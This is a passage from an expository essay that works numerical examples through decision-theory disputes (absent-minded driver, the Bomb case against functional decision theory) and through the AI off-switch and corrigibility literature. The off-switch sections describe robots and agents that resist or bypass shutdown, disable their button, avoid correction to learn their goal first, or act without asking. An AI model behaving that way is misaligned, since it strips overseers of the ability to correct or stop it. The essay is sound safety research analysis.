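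| Changing one exit at a time | Fixed at 3/5 | Varies | Fixed at 2/3 | All equal |
| Average per exit visited | Varies with p | Varies | Varies | About 0.53 |

Labels need the same care, because people have repeatedly swapped them. At one point Piccione and Rubinstein give the best plan as exiting with probability 2/3, when they mean 1/3. Their reply has the driver continuing with probability 5/9 when he should be exiting with that probability. Yudkowsky mistakenly puts him at the second exit with probability 3/5, then gives the correct odds in brackets. Some LessWrong readers simulated the trip to see how badly the 4/9 plan does, but at least one of their programs exits with probability 4/9 instead of continuing. That plan is worth 1.30, while the one they meant to test is worth 1.19. Both are worse than the best plan's 4/3, so the ranking was still correct and didn't expose the error. Comparing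 the output with a value worked out by hand would have.

### Which exit is this?

Dai told the commenters that finding the mistake was the easy part. He wanted a general procedure that makes the right decisions and also makes sense of the driver's beliefs, which people still disagree about.

The belief of 3/5 depends on a disputed way of counting. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" count awakenings, so on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3. "Halfers" keep it at 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. The driver's 3/5 is a thirder's answer. A halfer divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits on it. Under the plan, a third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds reach both, so the first exit gets 1/3 +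 1/3 = 2/3. With the other exit fixed, the value of p is now

2/3 × 2p + 1/3 × (4 - 3p) = 4/3 + p/3.

This halfer would rather continue with certainty, so the answer Aumann and his co-authors gave fails for him, as Piccione and Rubinstein noted. But *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz, 2008) argues that the paradox arises only for thirders. The two claims are compatible, because a halfer can also evaluate complete trips. If reaching an exit doesn't change the probability of any trip, each p is still worth 4p - 3p², and p = 2/3 is still best.

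Piccione and Rubinstein also showed how a halfer can lose money. Suppose Beauty is offered a bet at every awakening that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer accepts each time, so she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. This counts against halfers, but not decisively, because the fault may lie with the decision rule and not the belief. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a case with no coin toss and no dispute about probabilities, in which a causal decision theorist still makes choices that each look best individually but together produce a bad result.

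Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in any problem of this kind, an agent following the best plan has no reason to change any single action, provided that it counts visits as thirders do. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the idea to agents that face predictors. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real chooser or a simulation run by the predictor. Even under causal decision theory, taking one box instead of both then gains an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 - 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The method requires the predictor's response to change smoothly, or at least continuously, as the agent's probabilities change. If the response can jump, then in some problems no reasonable belief about being simulated makes causal decision theory agree with the best plan.

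## The bomb in the left box: when the sum is agreed and the verdict is not

The absent-minded driver's regret disappeared once people listed what each calculation held fixed. The same approach has not settled a case called Bomb. Critics and defenders of functional decision theory do the same two calculations and get the same numbers, but they disagree about which one the agent should act on.

### Choosing what a function returns

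Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Anyone who predicts the agent by modelling it accurately is working out the same function, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. To weigh an action, the agent supposes that the function returns it, changes everything that depends on the function's output to match, and leaves the rest of the world alone. On observation x, it picks the action a with the highest value of

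E(U | do(F(x) = a)).

F is the decision function, U is utility and E is expected value. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and recalculates whatever depends on it. Causal decision theory uses the same formula but replaces F(x) with the agent's physical action.

In Newcomb's problem the prediction depends on F, so a functional agent takes one box, as an evidential agent does. The two disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute F and the chance of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes.

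### Two calculations

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an agent choosing between two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10^-24). She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

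Let V be the value of the agent's life in dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor errs, so the policy costs 10^-24 × V on average. A policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless V exceeds $10^26, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. But once the agent has seen the bomb, taking Left costs V and taking Right still costs $100.

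| Calculation | Chance of a bomb in Left for an agent that takes it | Cost of Left | Cost of Right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy before the prediction | 10^-24 | 10^-24 × V | $100 | Left, unless V exceeds $10^26 |
| Choosing a box after seeing the bomb | 1 | V | $100 | Right, if V exceeds $100 |

Neither side disputes these numbers. MacAskill himself explains that the theory picks Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and the box would be empty. Abram Demski, who defended the theory in the comments, grants that an agent facing the bomb knows it has been unlucky.

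The example works without such an extreme error rate. If V is $10 million, Left is the better policy whenever the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 predictions.

### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees in the Left box, a gap Stuart Armstrong pointed out in another comment. A full policy includes one choice for an empty box and one for a bomb, so there are four policies to compare, as there were for Dai's two copies.

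| If Left is empty, take | If Left holds a bomb, take | Average cost if the simulation sees an empty box | Average cost if the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10^-24 × V | 10^-24 × V |
| Left | Right | $10^-22 | Just under $100 |
| Right | Left | About V | About $100 + 10^-24 × V |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left unless it holds a bomb. Nobody burns under that policy, and the theory's recommendation matches common sense. If the simulation sees a bomb instead, the theory recommends that the agent take Left and die.

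The policy calculation also requires the failure rate to hold for agents who would take Left. If 10^-24 is instead the predictor's error rate over all agents, and almost none of them would take Left, she could achieve it by predicting Right every time, and every agent who took Left would burn. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case so that the predictor considers how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb, and ties the failure rate to that situation. These changes leave the dispute as MacAskill intended it.

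Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a verdict of this kind. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can run a program that will cost the agent $1,000,000 unless it pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so their agent refuses. It refuses even after it receives the blackmail letter, when refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000.

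They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This is a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, which raises the cost to $1,100. The paper also gives the value of one-boxing as $999,000 in one place and as $990,000, the correct figure, in another. Redoing the sums catches both errors but can't settle whether the agent should refuse.

### Is Left a mistake?

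MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows the state of the world and the payoff of each action should take the action with the highest payoff. Taking the left box violates this principle.

Armstrong replied that the principle also rules out a choice many people find sensible. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she believes their promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can tell whether they will keep it with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for them as losing $1,000,000. Someone who will pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while someone who won't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. But once they reach the city, paying gains them nothing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay, but it doesn't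 persuade causal decision theorists, who think the hitchhiker shouldn't.

Demski's main defence was that a theory should be judged by the odds that define the problem, before the agent learns the outcome. He compared the critics to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compared them to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane foolish for boarding. Both comparisons leave out that the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler and the passengers can no longer change their decisions.

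MacAskill had an example against Demski's standard too. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tastes both kinds and finds that they prefer hummus. Their earlier beliefs make avocado seem the better choice, which is absurd. Demski answered that the standard applies to policies. If the chance of preferring avocado was 60%, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0, then always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6, while choosing whichever tastes better has an expected value of 1. This answers the objection completely, because both sides agreed that the person should choose hummus.

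*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that critics who use Bomb against FDT overlook the dependence between agent and predictor. That seems unfair to MacAskill, who describes the dependence but rejects FDT's treatment of it.

### A counterexample needs an agreed verdict

The picture frame refuted Euler's formula because anyone can check by counting that its corners minus its edges plus its faces don't equal 2. Dai's two-button example worked similarly because everyone involved preferred $10 to nothing. Bomb tests the claim that the choice functional decision theory recommends is the rational one. The calculation shows that the theory recommends Left, but a refutation also needs the premise that Left is irrational, which no calculation provides.

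*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) discusses a case similar to the bomb, in which a blackmailer has already threatened to reveal a ruinous secret unless paid $1. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

In 2022 a reader of Schwarz's blog suggested settling such disputes with unit tests, the automatic checks programmers run on their code. One program would take a decision problem and return a theory's strategy, and another would take the strategy and return a score. The reader claimed that only functional decision theory passes every test. Schwarz replied that somebody must decide what counts as passing, and that in his view functional decision theory fails every test in his post. Bomb supports his first point, because the scores depend on where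 the program starts. Left scores higher if the program runs the predictor and then fills the boxes, but Right scores higher if the bomb is already in the left box when the program starts. Writing the tests would make people specify which problem they mean, but they could still disagree about which one matters.

Defenders of the theory could have rejected Bomb as an illegitimate counterexample, and Demski came closest to doing so. He said that nobody should pose a decision problem without clearly specifying how agents come to be in it, and acknowledged that this might sound like an unprincipled rejection. But Bomb meets this condition once the missing details are filled in, and Demski accepted Left as the answer.

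In Newcomb's Revenge, from Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, so would-be two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and would-be one-boxers with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They excluded a mind reader much like this demon five years before Schwarz's paper, so they didn't invent the condition to escape his counterexample. But they say they can't define fairness formally. Schwarz sees no difference between this demon and the original one, because he thinks both reward a disposition.

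### How far to trust intuition

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that change with the wording. They point out that many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and full. The two problems have the same structure. In each, an agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards.

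A commenter on MacAskill's post attributed Bomb's appeal to another known weakness, the way people handle tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The commenter guessed that most people would refuse to press a button that pays $100 and has a 10^-24 chance of burning them to death, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. As a policy, taking Left then has an expected cost of $10^-21. Once the agent sees the fine, Left costs $1,000 and Right costs $100. The variation is useful because it removes the horror and keeps the structure. It probably weakens the intuition without removing it. The critics are judging an agent who is certain to lose, so a bias about small probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

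Readers may also have trouble believing the odds. Suppose an agent who plans to take Left thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who always plants a bomb. On seeing a bomb, the agent should consider fraud about 10^15 times as likely as an honest mistake. Someone imagining the scene may be reacting to that suspicion, which they are supposed to ignore. The possibility of fraud barely changes the policy calculation, though, since with V at $10 million it adds only one cent to the expected cost of Left.

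The intuition also has some merit, since it requires only a comparison between $100 and a death the agent can foresee, without probabilities or a theory of prediction. Defenders also rely on intuition when they say that the hitchhiker should pay, or that the better theory is the one whose followers end up richer. Anyone who discounts intuitions about strange cases should discount these too.

The two sides agree more about commitment. An agent that could commit itself before the prediction would do well to commit to Left, even by the standards of causal decision theory. MacAskill accepts that the best disposition may produce irrational acts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that functional decision theory is about which commitments to make, although the paper's author doesn't ultimately prefer that view. Under this proposal, both sides could keep their numbers,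 but defenders of functional decision theory would have to stop calling Left the rational choice.

### When a number is missing

Schwarz's other objection is that some examples can't be worked at all. F returns a particular action on a particular input by mathematical necessity. Supposing that it returns a different one is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 = 7337, and Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions. He has three worries:

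- In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If 6288 + 1048 were both 7336 and 7337, then 0 would equal 1, and multiplying by a million would make an empty box equal to a full one. Every action would then have every payoff.
- The agent's revised beliefs may not be probabilities. It stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something that follows from them, which the rules of probability forbid.
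- It isn't clear what else should change. If F returned something different in this problem, would it still return the same actions in other problems?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They say they don't know how to define the operation they need, so they give the agent a ready-made graph showing what depends on F. They write that working out such graphs from evidence may be the largest open problem for the theory.

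In Newcomb's problem, the theory's recommendation depends heavily on the graph. Let a be the probability that the million is in the box if F returns "one box", and b the probability if F returns "two boxes". One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × a and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × b + $1,000, so the agent should take one box if a - b is more than 0.001. For a predictor who simulates the agent with 99% accuracy, a - b is 0.98. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. If F has no effect on that pattern, a equals b and the theory recommends two boxes. Demski suggested that F might have some effect. Perhaps 10% of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale that also shaped the agent, so their choices would change along with the agent's. Nobody knows whether this would push a - b above 0.001.

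MacAskill also objected that a tiny change in how the predictor works could reverse the recommendation. Several commenters replied that this happens with any rule that picks the option with the highest value. They are right if a - b changes gradually, but nobody can tell whether it does without a way to calculate a - b.

Schwarz's example Procreation has the same gap. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make them miserable. They have reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, they might never have existed. Suppose a miserable life is worth 10, a happy one 20 and never existing 0, and let q be the probability that the father's choice would change with the theory's recommendation. Having children is worth 10 and not having them is worth 20 × (1 - q), so the theory recommends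 having children if q is more than 0.5. The reader who proposed unit tests objected that the two choices can't be linked like this, because the father's existence was not at stake in the same way. Schwarz answered that the person only has reason to believe the choices were the same, and asked for a proper application of the theory instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

Demski said the general difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. He argued that none could, partly because physics is itself mathematics, but later withdrew that argument. He also noted that Bomb doesn't depend on solving the problem. One can write Bomb as an ordinary single-player game, with a probability for each outcome under each policy, without supposing anything impossible. The two objections therefore apply to different examples, since Bomb has all its numbers but a disputed verdict,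 and the Scottish predictor is missing a number.

A programmer can supply such numbers by hand. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a simulation in which functional agents compete with agents following other theories. Such a simulation can show how functional decision theory performs once someone has specified which choices depend on each other, but not how an agent should discover those dependencies.

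The objection was still open in 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed it in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger asked whether Claude Opus 4.7's algorithm would be different if Claude Opus 4.6's were. The post concludes that functional decision theory gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. One commenter replied that causal decision theory also takes its graph as given, and that Pearl never really explains what an intervention is. The comparison is limited because, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody has shown how to infer the graphs their theory needs.

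Another commenter worked a case that goes slightly beyond exact copies. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They run the same program, written in two languages that differ only in swapping upper and lower case. Translating between the languages provably never changes what a program does, so if one agent cooperates, the other does too. The method works wherever someone can prove two programs equivalent, but it doesn't help with a model's next version.

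## The off switch: small examples that exposed the assumptions behind a proof

The dispute over the off-switch game, unlike the one over Bomb, is mostly about assumptions. Critics accept the game's main theorem and use worked examples to test whether a real machine would meet the theorem's conditions.

### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot play a game as partners. Both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them, so the robot has to learn them from the human's behaviour. Later papers call these assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a robot would let a human switch it off.

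The robot is considering a single action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows a good action and stops a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth more because it lets the robot use the human's knowledge of whether the action is good.

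The theorem generalises this. Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her. Then the robot never does worse, by its own estimate, by deferring than by acting or switching itself off. If it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, deferring is strictly better. Deferring beats the next best option by the smaller of the expected harm the human prevents (0.4 × 10 = 4) and the expected benefit she allows (0.6 × 10 = 6). Here the advantage is 4, the difference between the value of deferring (6) and the value of acting (2).

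The robot's incentive to defer depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If the switch triggered at random half the time, deferring would be worth 1, half as much as acting, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

The example makes it easy to see how much each condition contributes.

| Change to the example | Acting | Switching off | Deferring |
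|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Asking the human costs 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The human errs 20% of the time | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The human errs 50% of the time | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot is certain that the action is worth +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The robot is certain, and the human errs 1% of the time | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |

The original game has no charge for asking. Any cost above 4 makes the robot act without permission.

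If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 - 10e. This is less than 2, the value of acting, once e exceeds 0.4. The threshold depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good. If it assigns that a probability q of at least one half, acting is worth 20q - 10 and deferring is worth 10q - 10e, so it defers only if e is less than 1 - q. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to a human who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

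A robot can be right to act without letting a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot's confidence may be misplaced. If it is certain that an action is worth +10 to the human when the true value is -10, it expects to gain nothing by asking her, and even a 1% chance that she will decide wrongly is reason enough to act without asking. The human then loses 10, which she would almost certainly have avoided by pressing the switch.

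Designers can't avoid this problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful to its user.

One line of arithmetic also exposes a slip in the paper's formula for the advantage of deferring when the robot is certain of the action's value. Suppose the value is 10 and the human allows the action half the time. Deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 10, so the advantage is -5, but the printed formula gives +5 because its two cases are swapped. The printed formula can never be negative, so a robot certain of the value would defer to anybody, which contradicts the result the formula is supposed to prove. The proof of a later theorem contains the same swap, though the final formula there is correct. Neither slip affects the paper's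 conclusions.

### A sign error in the robot's goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if someone programs the robot wrongly. In his games, a robot chooses between a safe route, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one. The risky route is worth 2 - 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or -50. Only the human knows θ. The human tells the robot which route to take, and the robot treats the order as evidence about θ.

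The robot has the right formula with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the robot believes the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human orders. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in each of the other games, which adds at most 1.9 to her average, so no strategy can make it positive. If she always orders the better route, she averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 - 2.5 = -1.05.

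Carey then added a shutdown button, with shutdown worth 0 to the human, and tried several ways of making the robot respect it, with the same sign error in each.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Can the human expect a gain? | Condition of corrigibility violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | No | Shut down when told to |
| The robot is hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | Yes | None |
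| Hard-coded, but the robot can go round the place where the button works | Goes round | No | Don't prevent the button from being pressed |
| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down | No, the result is 0 | Don't press your own button |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and going round costs 0.01 | Accepts shutdown | Yes | None |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and going round gains 0.01 | Goes round | No | Don't prevent the button from being pressed |

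For the hard-coded robot, Carey gives a strategy worth 0.9. The human always orders the safe route and presses the button if the robot takes the other one, so she gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one. She can do better by ordering the risky route when θ = 0, which raises her average to 1.45. The button then prevents exactly the loss of 2.5 that the faulty robot used to cause.

The hard-coded robot still has a reason to avoid the button, because humans sometimes press buttons by mistake. Going round the button guarantees the robot its expected reward of 2 or 54. The reward of 100 removes this motive, but it is so large that even a sound robot heads straight for the button and never does any work. The last two versions are meant to make the robot indifferent, and whether they succeed depends on whether it loses or gains a trivial 0.01 by going round. Carey thought a gain just as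 realistic as a loss, because the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

A fourth condition requires any agents the robot builds to obey shutdown commands too. Going round the button can represent the robot removing it from itself or from a successor, so the versions in which the robot goes round the button also violate this condition.

The theorem still holds in these examples. The faulty robot is unsure about θ but thinks that carrying on is good for either value, so it gives no probability to the action being bad. The theorem guarantees only that deferring to a rational human will be no worse than carrying on, and here even a small chance of human error makes it worse. Carey agrees that the theorem applies if the robot's beliefs and reward formula contain no errors. The games show that a condition of the theorem can fail where people would want to use the result. In Lakatos's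 terms they are neither global nor local counterexamples, since the conclusion and every step of the proof still hold.

Carey's other example involves a different bug. Suppose a robot obeys the human for a trial period, checks whether it can predict her choices, and acts on its own only if it can. The trial is meant to detect a faulty model. But suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, records both as the same action, and always performs the bad one. It sees the human choose this single action every time, so it scores its predictions as perfect. After the trial it does the bad action forever, and so never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

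Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module whose code is simple enough for someone to verify. The module must work even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and it must be able to override the robot's actions. The robot must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system could probably be described within CIRL, but did not describe one.

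### More rounds and smaller questions

Other researchers later kept the robot's programming correct but changed the game, which originally lasted one round. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth -1 each time and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it can stay on, propose the second action and earn up to 99, so it ignores the instruction even though the human is rational and the robot understands her correctly.

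Letting the human also answer "wait" fixes this, because she can reject one action without ending the game. "Shut down" then means that nothing the robot might do is worth staying on for, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

Longer games also make the human's job harder, because she may have to approve a plan with many steps, and people judge long plans badly. She could instead approve one small step at a time, which makes her errors rarer but multiplies the number of questions. An assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. If each question burdens the human, the robot will skip those whose answers it confidently predicts. Splitting up the plan therefore restores the theorem's condition that the human is reliable, but breaks its condition that asking is no burden.

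The failures here are milder than Carey's. A robot that stays on after its human rejects a plan usually pauses or proposes something else instead of carrying out the rejected plan. For this reason, the researchers suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, though nobody has yet shown how much protection a given degree provides.

### A human who sees less than the robot

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its main example, a robot has code that would delete files the human no longer wants. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table gives the value of running it.

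| Human's computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0 the human expects (3 - 5)/2 = -1 from saying yes, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (-1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over all cases is 1.

The robot can do better by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. The human answers as before, and the average is (3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best possible result for the pair, and it requires the robot to act without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither has a false belief.

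The loss occurs because the robot can't say which code it has. If it could, it would always ask, the human would run only matching code, and the average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a robot able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer. But they also give examples in which a partial improvement (a better-informed human, a less-informed robot or a limited channel between them) makes the robot defer less often under the best strategy.

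Unlike the faulty robot in Carey's games, this one serves the human well by not asking. The example shows that obedience doesn't always produce the best results, so a designer who wants a robot that always asks may have to accept somewhat worse ones. Not asking becomes worrying if the robot is also wrong about what the human wants.

### Learning first and deferring later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted an important limitation of their game, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the running example, if the human errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4. If discovering the action's true value reduces the robot's payoff by 1, disabling the switch and finding out is worth 5.

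*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the former explanatory site Arbital, turns this into an objection to the whole approach. In its example, an AI gives equal probability to three possible goals, and no outcome is good under all three. The AI begins to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and that one of the other two is right, but it can't tell which.

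The article uses only symbols, so suppose that the AI could score 10 on the right goal if it knew which one that was, or 5 on either goal by compromising. The humans know the right goal but are less capable, and would score 7 without the AI. If the AI picks one of the two remaining goals, it scores 5 on average, the same as if it compromises. Shutting down leads to a score of 7, so the AI should welcome it.

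The article gives five options, including these, and then adds a sixth, in which the AI avoids shutdown, studies the humans until it knows the right goal, and then pursues it. If the AI identifies the goal correctly with probability r and scores 0 otherwise, this option is worth 10r, which beats shutting down if r is above 0.7. An AI that is still uncertain about the goal can therefore have enough reason to resist shutdown if it expects to become certain later.

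Hiding the evidence doesn't solve the problem. The AI defers because it believes that what humans do depends on which goal is right, and this also lets it learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour revealed nothing about the goal, the AI would have no reason to defer to them.

The AI's uncertainty also doesn't help if it is about something unimportant. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the exchange between supporters and critics of assistance games, gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only of the colour. Carey's faulty robot likewise doesn't know θ but would take the risky route for either value.

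### Can't any method fail if someone builds it wrongly?

Defenders of assistance games have a reasonable answer to the Arbital example. If the AI really would find the right goal and score 10, people are better off when it refuses to shut down, and it stops deferring only when it no longer needs correcting. If it settles on a wrong goal, perhaps because its designers gave the right one no probability at the start, the defenders blame that starting point and say any method can fail if someone implements it badly. They add, fairly, that "The Off-Switch Game" never claimed to solve the problem under Carey's assumptions and warns that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

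This is a good defence of the theorem but a weaker defence of relying on it for safety. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". People want an off switch mainly for occasions when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only when the robot's beliefs, reward formula and model of the human are all sound will tend to fail on those occasions.

Methods also differ in how much has to be right for them to work. In Carey's games, hard-coding obedience raised the human's average from -1.05 to 1.45 despite the sign error, which the CIRL robot did not tolerate. The hard-coded rule stopped working once the robot could bypass the button. A designer learns more from comparing proposals on the same planted error than from knowing that all of them can fail.

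How often the favourable conditions hold in practice is an empirical question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems will mostly treat their goals as settled rather than uncertain, but acknowledges rival views, including the view that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable.

Pessimistic theorems have the same weakness. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not but drops it when asked. The theorem might not apply to an agent with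 preferences of that kind. Thorstad accepts the proof for the sake of argument but questions whether it supports fears of catastrophe without further assumptions.

### Rewarding the robot as if it had refused

Later proposals differ over whether to keep the robot's uncertainty about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps it and adds preferences that leave some options unranked. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the robot a small set of separate utilities and proves it corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, these utilities have a strict order of priority, and the proof doesn't require that uncertainty.

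*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a three-step method for converting almost any goal into a corrigible version. The proposal, first posted in October 2025, treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal.

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways.
2. Score each action by how well the original goal would expect to do if the agent took that action and refused all updates. Use this score even if the agent accepts them.
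3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

The agent cares only about the score of its current choice. That score already includes long-term effects, so the agent can still act sensibly without wanting to survive to see the results.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target on a grid. On the way it crosses a tile that usually sends a shutdown request, and a button off the direct path disables the tile. The paper ranks the options in words and a diagram. A numerical version can use some settings from one of Hudson's experiments: the target is worth 32, each step reduces its value by 5%, the tile sends a request 90% of the time, and the bonus is 8. Suppose also that the direct path takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14.

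| Route | Response to a request | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct | Accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| By way of the button | Refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| By way of the button | Accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by going directly and refusing shutdown. If it couldn't refuse, it would do best by taking the detour. After the transformation, it does best by going directly and accepting shutdown. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes, so it doesn't seek shutdown as it did when Carey offered a reward of 100.

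In training, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the grid and 92% in another. With a 90% request rate, this was about the maximum possible. Four other methods stayed below 10%. One of these used an agent that could not refuse, much like Carey's hard-coded robot, and in most runs the agent learned to press the button that disabled the requests.

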